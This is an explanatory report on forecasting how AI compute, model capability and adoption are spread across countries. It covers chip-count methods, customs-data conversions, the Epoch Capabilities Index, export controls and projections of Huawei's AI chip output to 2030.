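# Forecasting the uneven spread of AI capability and compute across countries

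## What is being forecast, and why countries differ

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on specialised computer chips, and a few countries hold most of them. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The strongest models come from companies in the same two countries. Everyone else rents chips, pays for access to foreign models or downloads the models that some developers publish. Governments, companies and researchers try to forecast how this unevenness will change because it affects economic growth, security and whether one country can slow AI development by acting alone.

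A forecast of how AI spreads across countries may concern compute, capability or adoption. Compute is computing power for training and running AI models, and forecasters measure it in chips, operations per second or electrical power. Capability is what a country's best model can do, usually compared with the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given date. Adoption is the share of a country's people or firms that use AI.

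A country can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. The United States has most of the compute and most of the frontier models, yet only 33.0% of its working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That put it 21st in the world on Microsoft's figures, as reported in Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. Singapore reached 64.3% in the same ranking, although it has no frontier developer and all countries outside the United States and China together hold only about 18% of compute. China has about a tenth of the compute and a developer, Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model is among the strongest that anyone can download. Its measured adoption was only 15.4% in an earlier Microsoft reading, reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). That figure calls for caution and may be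 too low. Microsoft sells AI products and bases its estimates on usage data from its own platforms, whose coverage of parts of China is limited, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes. Microsoft plans to count more services in its next edition, which should raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

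A claim that China is catching up, or falling behind, therefore means little until the reader knows which quantity the forecaster had in mind.

### Training a model and running one

Training and running AI models both require compute. In training, a developer uses enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips per request, but the total grows with the number of users and how much they ask for. A country can run models at home without a training cluster, or send requests abroad if it has no suitable chips.

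*The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot in which the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, tried to map the difference. Researchers used the public websites of six large cloud providers to record which types of AI chip each offered in each location. They found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD members hosted public cloud compute fit for training advanced systems, four more hosted compute fit only for running them, and the other members hosted none. The method records whether a type of chip is present but not how many there are, so a country with one modest cluster looks the same as a country with fifty. It also leaves out private and government clusters. The data are three years old, and compute has been built very quickly since then. The pilot still gives a fair idea of how few governments have training-grade compute within their own jurisdiction.

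### From chip design to rented computing

Most of the world's AI compute comes out of a single supply chain, and no country holds all of it.

| Step | What it yields | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The plan of the chip | Mainly American companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google); Huawei in China |
| Fabrication | Logic wafers, the silicon that does the calculating | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines |
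| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, stacks that feed data to the logic | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea; Micron of the United States |
| Packaging | Logic and memory joined in one unit | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |
| Data centre | Working servers, with power and cooling | The United States above all, then China |
| Cloud rental | Use of the servers over the internet | Mainly American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle); Alibaba and others in China |

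A count of finished chips doesn't show which of these steps is limiting production. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, two chips of similar power may need very different amounts of memory or packaging, so a memory shortage can affect one chip designer much more than another. A country's compute in 2028 could depend as much on a Korean memory plant as on its own budget. China has been building a smaller supply chain of its own because export controls (government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related services to certain countries) cut it off from much of the main one.

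The last two rows of the table cause most of the problems in national statistics. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and a company with its headquarters in one country may put its data centres in another. For example, the Emirati company G42 will build a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies, according to announcements collected in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. The compute will be in the UAE, but much of its use may be American. Discussing Malaysia in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the compute policy analyst Lennart Heim likewise noted that a company barred from buying chips can still log in to a data centre elsewhere. Forecasters who agree about every chip can therefore publish different national totals, depending on how they assign chips to countries.

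### How capability travels without chips

AI capability can spread between countries in more ways than compute can, because chips must be physically shipped, while a trained model is a file and the method for making it is an idea. Developers learn from one another's published research. They can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model's answers but not to its parameters or the chips that produced them.

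Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes, are the most direct route for capability to spread between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint on national dependence on foreign AI, describes a July 2026 test of the open-weight model Kimi K3's hacking ability, run jointly by the British and American governments. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers of those models would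 not see that performance, and hacking is only one skill. A country that downloads Kimi K3 gets a great deal of capability, though less than the frontier. It also needs to own or rent chips to run the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too large for the memory of any single chip.

Cloud access can give a country frontier models, but only for as long as the supplier's government allows it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model this way, which is a large part of why open weights appeal to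 countries with no frontier developer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasting capability requires a scale to measure it on. Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) work poorly over long periods because models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 description) into a single score for each model. When some models have been tested on the same two benchmarks, their results show which benchmark is harder. A chain of such comparisons links an old model to a new one even if the two never took the same test.

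The arithmetic comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Take two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, with no information about a model's compute, maker or release date. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

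Because those two anchors are a choice, a score of 150 does not mean 15% more of anything than a score of 130. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the modelling assumptions also determine the size of the intervals, as with IQ, so a ten-point gain at one place on the scale need not equal a ten-point gain at another. This is one good reason to express the gap between countries as a capability lag, the number of months since the frontier was where the follower's best model is now. Calculating a lag requires only the order of the scores and their dates. However, a lag based on ECI still reflects only the skills that the index's benchmarks test. Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, funded the paper behind the method and some of its staff helped write it, although the index belongs to Epoch.

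### Three families of method

Exposure analysis estimates which countries a given change in AI or chip supply would affect most. The analyst multiplies each sector's share of a country's jobs, output or trade by an estimate of how strongly the change would affect that sector, then adds up the results. A country with many office workers scores high for AI that does office work, while a country of smallholder farmers scores low. The method doesn't estimate how likely the change is or when it will come. It also leaves out how firms and workers would adapt, because the weights describe the economy as last surveyed. High exposure can help or harm a country, depending on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive.

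Spillover models estimate how a change in one country affects others through links such as trade, investment or the copying of a leader's methods. For trade, modellers usually use an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other, so they can trace how a lost shipment of chips affects the production of cars, phones and servers. Cueto (2026), in *US AI imports surge, report finds*, cites an estimate by the credit insurer Allianz Trade that trade in goods AI depends on, broadly defined, came to $3.8 trillion in 2025, or 15% of world trade, with Asia supplying most of the exports. Spillover models take the initial change as given rather than forecasting it, and they assume that links measured in ordinary years will hold in a crisis.

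The links are also hard to measure. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, illustrates this with the United States, which makes roughly 10% of the world's chips and uses about a quarter. Its net imports should therefore be about 15% of world production, but its customs records for 2023 show $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. Customs records count a chip inside an imported server or phone as part of that device, so a model that relies on the chip category of the trade statistics will miss it.

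Diffusion models assume that a technology spreads in a regular pattern. The forecaster either fits a curve, often an S-curve, to past adoption and extends it, or measures how far one country trails another and assumes that the delay will persist or shrink at a steady rate. Both methods estimate when a follower will reach a given level, but they cannot predict a break in the pattern, such as a new export control, or explain why one country trails another. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the logistic S-curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them, not just whether they do.

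### How long earlier technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the standard historical reference. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, in fields including transport, steel, electricity and computing. Countries adopted these technologies on average 45 years after their invention, and newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

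Comin and Hobijn estimated the 45 years with a model, using data on quantities, such as the number of machines in use or the output made with them, rather than records of first use. In their model, a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions, and the adoption lag is the time between the appearance of the best version a country uses and the country's adoption of it. The first few versions add a lot to productivity and later ones add less, so growth in use is steep at the start and then flattens. This let them infer how late a country began from how much its curve bends at a given date. The 2008 version of the paper obtained precise and plausible lags for two thirds of its 1,278 pairs of country and technology. The average lag in that version was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between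 countries 18%, so the average is a poor guide to any one new technology, including AI.

Later work separated when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily it is used there. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, gave each country the same basic curve, shifted sideways for a later start and up or down for heavier or lighter use. Over two centuries, the lags of rich and poor countries converged while their levels of use diverged. A later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the analysis to 31 technologies. It found an average lag of 41 years, and that developing economies used a technology 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

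A chatbot can become available in most countries on the day of its release, so countries may well differ more in how deeply they use AI than in when they get it. Depth of use is also harder to observe. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, which counts someone who tried one once the same as someone who works with one all day.

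## Counting the world's AI chips by country

Forecasts of compute start from an estimate of the chips each country already has, but no official count exists. Cloud companies treat the number of chips at each site as highly confidential, according to a study that TIME covered. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, adds that countries have no common reporting standard and may withhold figures for security reasons. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence: customs records that show where chips were shipped, company accounts that show who bought them, cloud providers' catalogues, and news about data centres.

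### From a customs value to a number of chips

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer in October 2026 and updated it in November. The explorer combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because customs records miss chips that Chinese companies make and sell at home. The resulting shares of AI compute accumulated since 2022 are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Because these shares are cumulative, a change in one year's deliveries moves them only slowly.

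Customs officers record a category of goods and a value in dollars, not operations per second. Any analyst who wants to turn the dollars into compute needs some version of this formula:

H100e = V × a × s × r / p

Here V is the customs value, a is the share of that value that comes from AI servers, s is the share of a server's price that pays for its AI chips, p is the price of one chip, and r is the chip's rated performance relative to an H100. V comes from the customs record, and the analyst has to estimate the rest.

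Each country's share of the world's AI chips is difficult to measure because international customs categories include none for AI chips. One category covers processors of every kind. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* reports that world imports in this category fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023. Sales of AI compute surged in 2023, so ordinary processors must dominate the category. Chips inside finished servers are instead counted with computers and office machines.

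A sudden jump in trade can help identify AI servers. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1,874 million in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia's demand for ordinary computers did not grow hundreds of times over in two years, so it is reasonable to treat nearly all of the March 2025 figure as AI servers and set a at 1.

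If AI chips account for 70% of a server's price, with the rest going to ordinary processors, memory, networking and the assembler's margin, the AI chips were worth $1.31 billion. The World Bank cites a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. At $35,000 per chip, the month's shipments contained about 37,500 chips. If each performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, the total is about 86,000 H100e.

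Suppose the servers contained H200s instead. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so r is 1. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites reports that sellers were offering it to China at $27,000, against roughly $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. At $27,000, the same $1.31 billion buys about 48,600 chips, or 48,600 H100e. The estimate falls by more than two fifths even though the customs value is unchanged. IFP adds that large customers negotiate prices privately, so even an analyst who knows the chip model has to guess what the buyer paid.

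Multiplying the March figure by twelve would also be a mistake, because buyers were rushing to take delivery before a planned American export rule took effect.

### How re-exports distort the count

A server can cross several borders before it is used, and trade statistics count each crossing. AEI points out that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip shipped from one to the other counts as an additional export. Hong Kong, a re-export hub, therefore ranks first in OEC's list of processor importers.

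The usual remedy is to subtract a country's exports from its imports and assume that the difference stayed there. This works only if someone records the goods when they leave. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who relies on Malaysia's records will therefore count $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia that China's records place in China, or between 80,000 and 150,000 H100e under the assumptions above. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but mismatches can also have ordinary causes, such as the two customs services classifying a shipment differently.

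Assembling servers from imported chips also distorts net imports measured in dollars. Mexico supplies about a quarter of America's AI-related imports, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. A chip from Taiwan may enter Mexico as a component and leave for Texas inside a finished server. Mexico's net imports should then be zero, but the server is worth more than the chip, so subtracting exports from imports in dollars gives a negative number. The analyst has to convert both flows into chips before subtracting, which means relying on guesses about prices twice.

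These errors are unlikely to change the broad result that the United States has several times as much compute as China. But for a trading hub like Malaysia or Singapore, they could be as large as the country's whole stock of chips, so forecasters should be cautious about customs-based figures for either country.

### Counting by owner

Epoch AI also publishes a count of chips by owner, regardless of country. It begins with the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have sold or deployed. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI takes revenue from company accounts, splits it between products and divides by an estimated average price. This is much the same arithmetic as the customs conversion, but with better information on which products sold. Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports of large purchases.

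Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. These figures imply that the world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which Chinese companies held little more than 1 million.

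Epoch AI's figure for China is 5% here and 10% in its import data, partly because the owner count excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. If customs data record some of those chips on arrival, as China's records of servers from Malaysia suggest they can, the import count will include them. The dates of the two counts also differ, but that probably doesn't explain much, because China's share had been falling and a later count should show a lower figure.

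Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes further limits of the owner count. Epoch AI infers Chinese purchases largely from the type of chip, because Huawei's chips, and models such as Nvidia's H20 that American designers adapted to the export controls, go overwhelmingly to Chinese buyers. It puts a significant minority of the world's compute in a category called "Other", with no owner named. Chip designers also record a sale when they deliver to the first buyer, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. The first buyer is often not the final one and may be a company that assembles servers. This helps to explain why the World Bank, using Nvidia's accounts, attributes only about half of the company's revenue in the year to January 2025 to the United States, and 13% to China.

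Both of Epoch AI's counts measure rated operations, but chips with the same rating do not all perform equally well. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's compute on this measure, but Epoch AI warns that the ratings may not reflect real performance. Memory matters a great deal when a chip runs a model rather than trains one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. A country's share of H100e could therefore differ noticeably from its share of useful inference.

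Counts also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips totaling about 2 million H100e, nearly twice the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

### Counting sites

A more direct method is to list individual data centres. Epoch AI's dataset of AI clusters (groups of connected chips that can work on one task) relies on public information about each site. Index.vn reports that the United States has about 75% of compute and China around 10%, based on Epoch AI's data through the end of 2025. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than those Epoch AI has published itself.

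The cluster data are biased toward American sites. American companies announce their largest sites to investors and local planners, while Chinese operators have good reasons to say little. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the data through July 2025, treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had so little information on Chinese projects. The American share of known clusters is thus probably higher than the American share of all clusters, but no one can say by how much without knowing what is missing.

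The OECD's survey of cloud providers does not depend on such announcements. Its 2023 pilot covered 187 cloud regions, 101 of them in OECD member countries. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, published by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues in October 2025, sets out the full method for counting regions and rating their chips. The OECD has since automated the work with software that queries seven providers directly and records the chips in each availability zone, a unit smaller than a region that may contain one or more data centres.

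Each zone's grade depends on the best chip available there. A top-grade chip can train models, a second-grade chip can adapt existing models but not train new ones, and a third-grade chip can only run them. These grades are coarse, since Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, shares the top grade with the far more powerful B300. The seven providers also don't yet include Huawei, or Oracle and CoreWeave, which are two of OpenAI's three main compute suppliers.

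Counting cloud regions gives very different results from counting chips. The United States and China together host nearly half of the cloud regions suited to AI, according to OODA Loop's summary of the OECD work. An earlier census described by TIME found that China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, but that the most advanced chips were concentrated in American regions. According to University of Oxford figures cited in Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only 33 countries host any AI compute, and 24 of them have compute fit for training.

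| Count | What it measures | Date | US share | China share | Known omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute by the country where it ended up | Since 2022; published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Who owns or rents the chips; shipments that customs records miss |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Compute by the company that owns it | End of 2025 | At least 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips; location; compute that Chinese companies rent abroad |
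| Epoch AI, clusters, as reported by Index.vn | Compute at sites with public information | End of 2025 | About 75% | About 10% | Sites without public information, above all in China |
| OECD cloud survey, as reported by OODA Loop | Cloud regions with AI chips | Published 2025 | Nearly half, together with China | Included in the US figure | Number of chips; private and government clusters |

The American figures in the first three rows agree more closely than they should, given that they measure different things. The second row includes some compute in data centres that American companies have built abroad. It also counts only the five largest American owners, so the full American share by ownership must be above 71% and may well exceed the share by location.

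### Where a chip stands, who owns it and who rents it

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune (2025) recounts. They used the data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

Suppose an American cloud company owns a chip in a Malaysian data centre and rents it to Chinese engineers, who train a model on it. In a count by location, such as one from customs records, the chip belongs to Malaysia. In Epoch AI's count by owner, it belongs to the United States, because Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the cloud company and not to the customer. In a count by use, it belongs to China. All three answers are correct, but a forecaster who adds Malaysia's total from the count by location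 to China's total from the count by use will include the chip twice.

Counts of chips by the country using them are rare because cloud companies do not publish customer lists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total in April 2026 at about 2.8 million H100e, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. That is more than twice China's total in the count by owner for the end of 2025. The remote portion is uncertain, but ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts it at roughly a fifth of China's supply in November 2026.

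Even ownership can be hard to establish. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. According to C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. An analyst who assigned chips to the country where their owner is registered would count all of this hardware as Singapore's.

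For American AI developers, the distinction mostly changes which company the chips are counted under, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent chiefly from other American companies. For China, Southeast Asia and the Gulf states, it can change the country. In a study listed in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities add the nationality of the chip's designer as another level, and argue that the right level depends on what a government wants to achieve. A government that wants to inspect data centres or plan its electricity supply needs to know where the chips are. Forecasting which country will train strong models requires knowing who uses the chips, and the data on users is the worst of all these counts.

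### Compute in low- and middle-income countries

The World Bank's figures cover many countries that barely appear in a count of AI chips. As of June 2025, high-income countries hosted 86% of the systems on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and 97% of the list's computing capacity. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people and produce 15% of its output, but they had 3% of the systems and 1% of the capacity, and low-income countries had none.

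The gap is narrower for co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their own servers. High-income countries had 77% of co-location capacity, measured in megawatts, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Sub-Saharan Africa, with 16% of the world's population, had about 1%. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Türkiye do better than most countries in their income groups, and many of them are regional hubs.

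Neither series measures AI chips. Much of the equipment in a co-location centre stores data or runs websites, and the large cloud companies keep most of their AI chips in their own buildings. The TOP500 depends on operators submitting their machines. It puts China's share of world capacity at 2%, which is far below any of Epoch AI's figures, and the World Bank itself considers this a likely underestimate. I would read these numbers as evidence of which countries have the power supply, connections and customers for large computing sites, rather than as shares of AI compute.

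More importantly, the World Bank notes that a country can use compute located abroad. Its report examines four inputs to AI (connectivity, compute, data and skills) and finds that compute is the most traded. The United States supplied 87% of the world's cloud computing exports from 2016 to 2021, while China's share rose from 1% to 6%. Official statistics recorded $8.3 billion of American cloud exports in 2023. That equals only 4% of the revenue of the three largest providers, which suggests that the statistics leave out much of what foreign customers rent.

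Renting also has drawbacks. Responses slow down as the distance to the data centre grows, which matters for uses such as live speech recognition, and data held abroad fall under foreign law. A country also needs reliable internet connections and customers who can pay. Amazon's cloud service charged $98 an hour for a virtual machine with H100 computing power, against $0.004 for its cheapest ordinary one. High-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14% and lower-middle-income countries 2%, while the share of low-income countries rounded to zero.

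## Forecasting China's compute to 2030

China gets AI compute from five sources: legal chip imports, domestic production, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese companies, smuggling, and rental of data centres in other countries. A forecaster estimates each source separately and adds them up. American export controls affect all five, so anyone forecasting China's compute also has to predict US policy, which has changed several times since 2022.

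### American export controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS tightened the rules a year later. It stopped testing how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and began testing the chip's performance relative to its size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch indirect shipments, and covered more chipmaking equipment, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

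In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025 it set out further checks for chip factories to make (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). The same month it published, but never enforced, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the number that many countries could easily obtain (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

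In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the more powerful H200. McGuire argues against this loosening in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The latest change, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the rental of American chips in data centres outside China.

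### Legal imports and chips made abroad

Legal imports are hard to predict, though easy to count afterwards. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e of compute, before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes H200 shipments as stalled while Beijing promoted Chinese chips.

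A million H200s would add a million H100e, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. A forecast of legal imports therefore depends less on Nvidia's capacity than on whether the US and Chinese governments both approve the sales in the same year.

Chips made abroad for Chinese companies are harder to separate out. Epoch AI reports that Huawei acquired roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 despite the controls. Many reportedly went into Huawei's Ascend chips, so if those chips are counted as domestic production, adding the wafers would count them twice. The November 2026 rule narrows this source further. Factories anywhere now generally need a licence to ship advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

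### From memory wafers to compute

Huawei designs most of the AI chips that China makes. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

The 2026 figure is the sum across chip types, each with its own source of memory. The last column of the table below uses Epoch AI's conversion, in which one Ascend 950 equals about half an H100. The value for the 910C is Epoch AI's total minus the values for the other chips.

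| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. More than two fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026 relies on foreign memory. Most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Chinese companies built before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year.

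For 2028 Epoch AI works forward from memory production:

H100e = W × u × k

W is the number of silicon wafers that Chinese memory makers turn into HBM for Huawei, u is the usable memory from each wafer after defects, and k is the compute that Huawei pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch AI bases W on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as rival Chinese designers take more of it. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. The result for 2028 is about 1 million H100e, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

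The same calculation for Nvidia shows that memory is Huawei's main limit now, and that the weakness of each chip will limit it increasingly from 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is about 100 times.

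Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028 even though it rises slightly in absolute terms, because Nvidia's output quadruples. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, since the 2028 figure includes only chips with Chinese HBM. In 2026, those chips amount to about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output, so Huawei's share doubles when only they are counted in both years.

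The 2028 figure also leaves out chips with slower memory, which are half of Huawei's units in 2026 and need no foreign HBM. Epoch AI omits them because Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more of them, but it concedes that plans can change if memory is scarce enough. The 1% is therefore better treated as a low case than a central forecast.

### Why each chip lags

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei can make up some of the difference with larger pieces of silicon, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good pieces is

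Y = e^(−dA)

where A is the area of each piece and d the density of defects. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of pieces of 800 square millimetres would work. This probably explains why Huawei cut the two logic pieces in its flagship from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would double the share of good pieces, from 18% to 35%.

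Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic in its AI chips in 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to do so in 2028.

Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that China starts production on 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and devotes 30% of them to HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI calls the assumption optimistic, but production could plausibly grow more than tenfold in two years, so any single number for 2030 is very uncertain.

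Measuring in H100e may overstate or understate Huawei's output, depending on the use. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so developers get less of the chips' rated speed. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). But memory bandwidth matters more for inference, and by that measure Epoch AI puts Huawei's HBM-based output at 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, rather than 1%.

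The comparison is also between two companies, so the ratio of Huawei to Nvidia shouldn't be quoted as the ratio of China to the United States. Nvidia sells to the whole world, American companies also use chips from Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Production estimates don't show whether the chips end up in working data centres, but satellite images of one large site in Inner Mongolia offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to date the opening of each building, mainly from finished construction and moving cooling fans. It estimates that the site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. The August figure equals about 9% of Huawei's estimated production for the year. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028.

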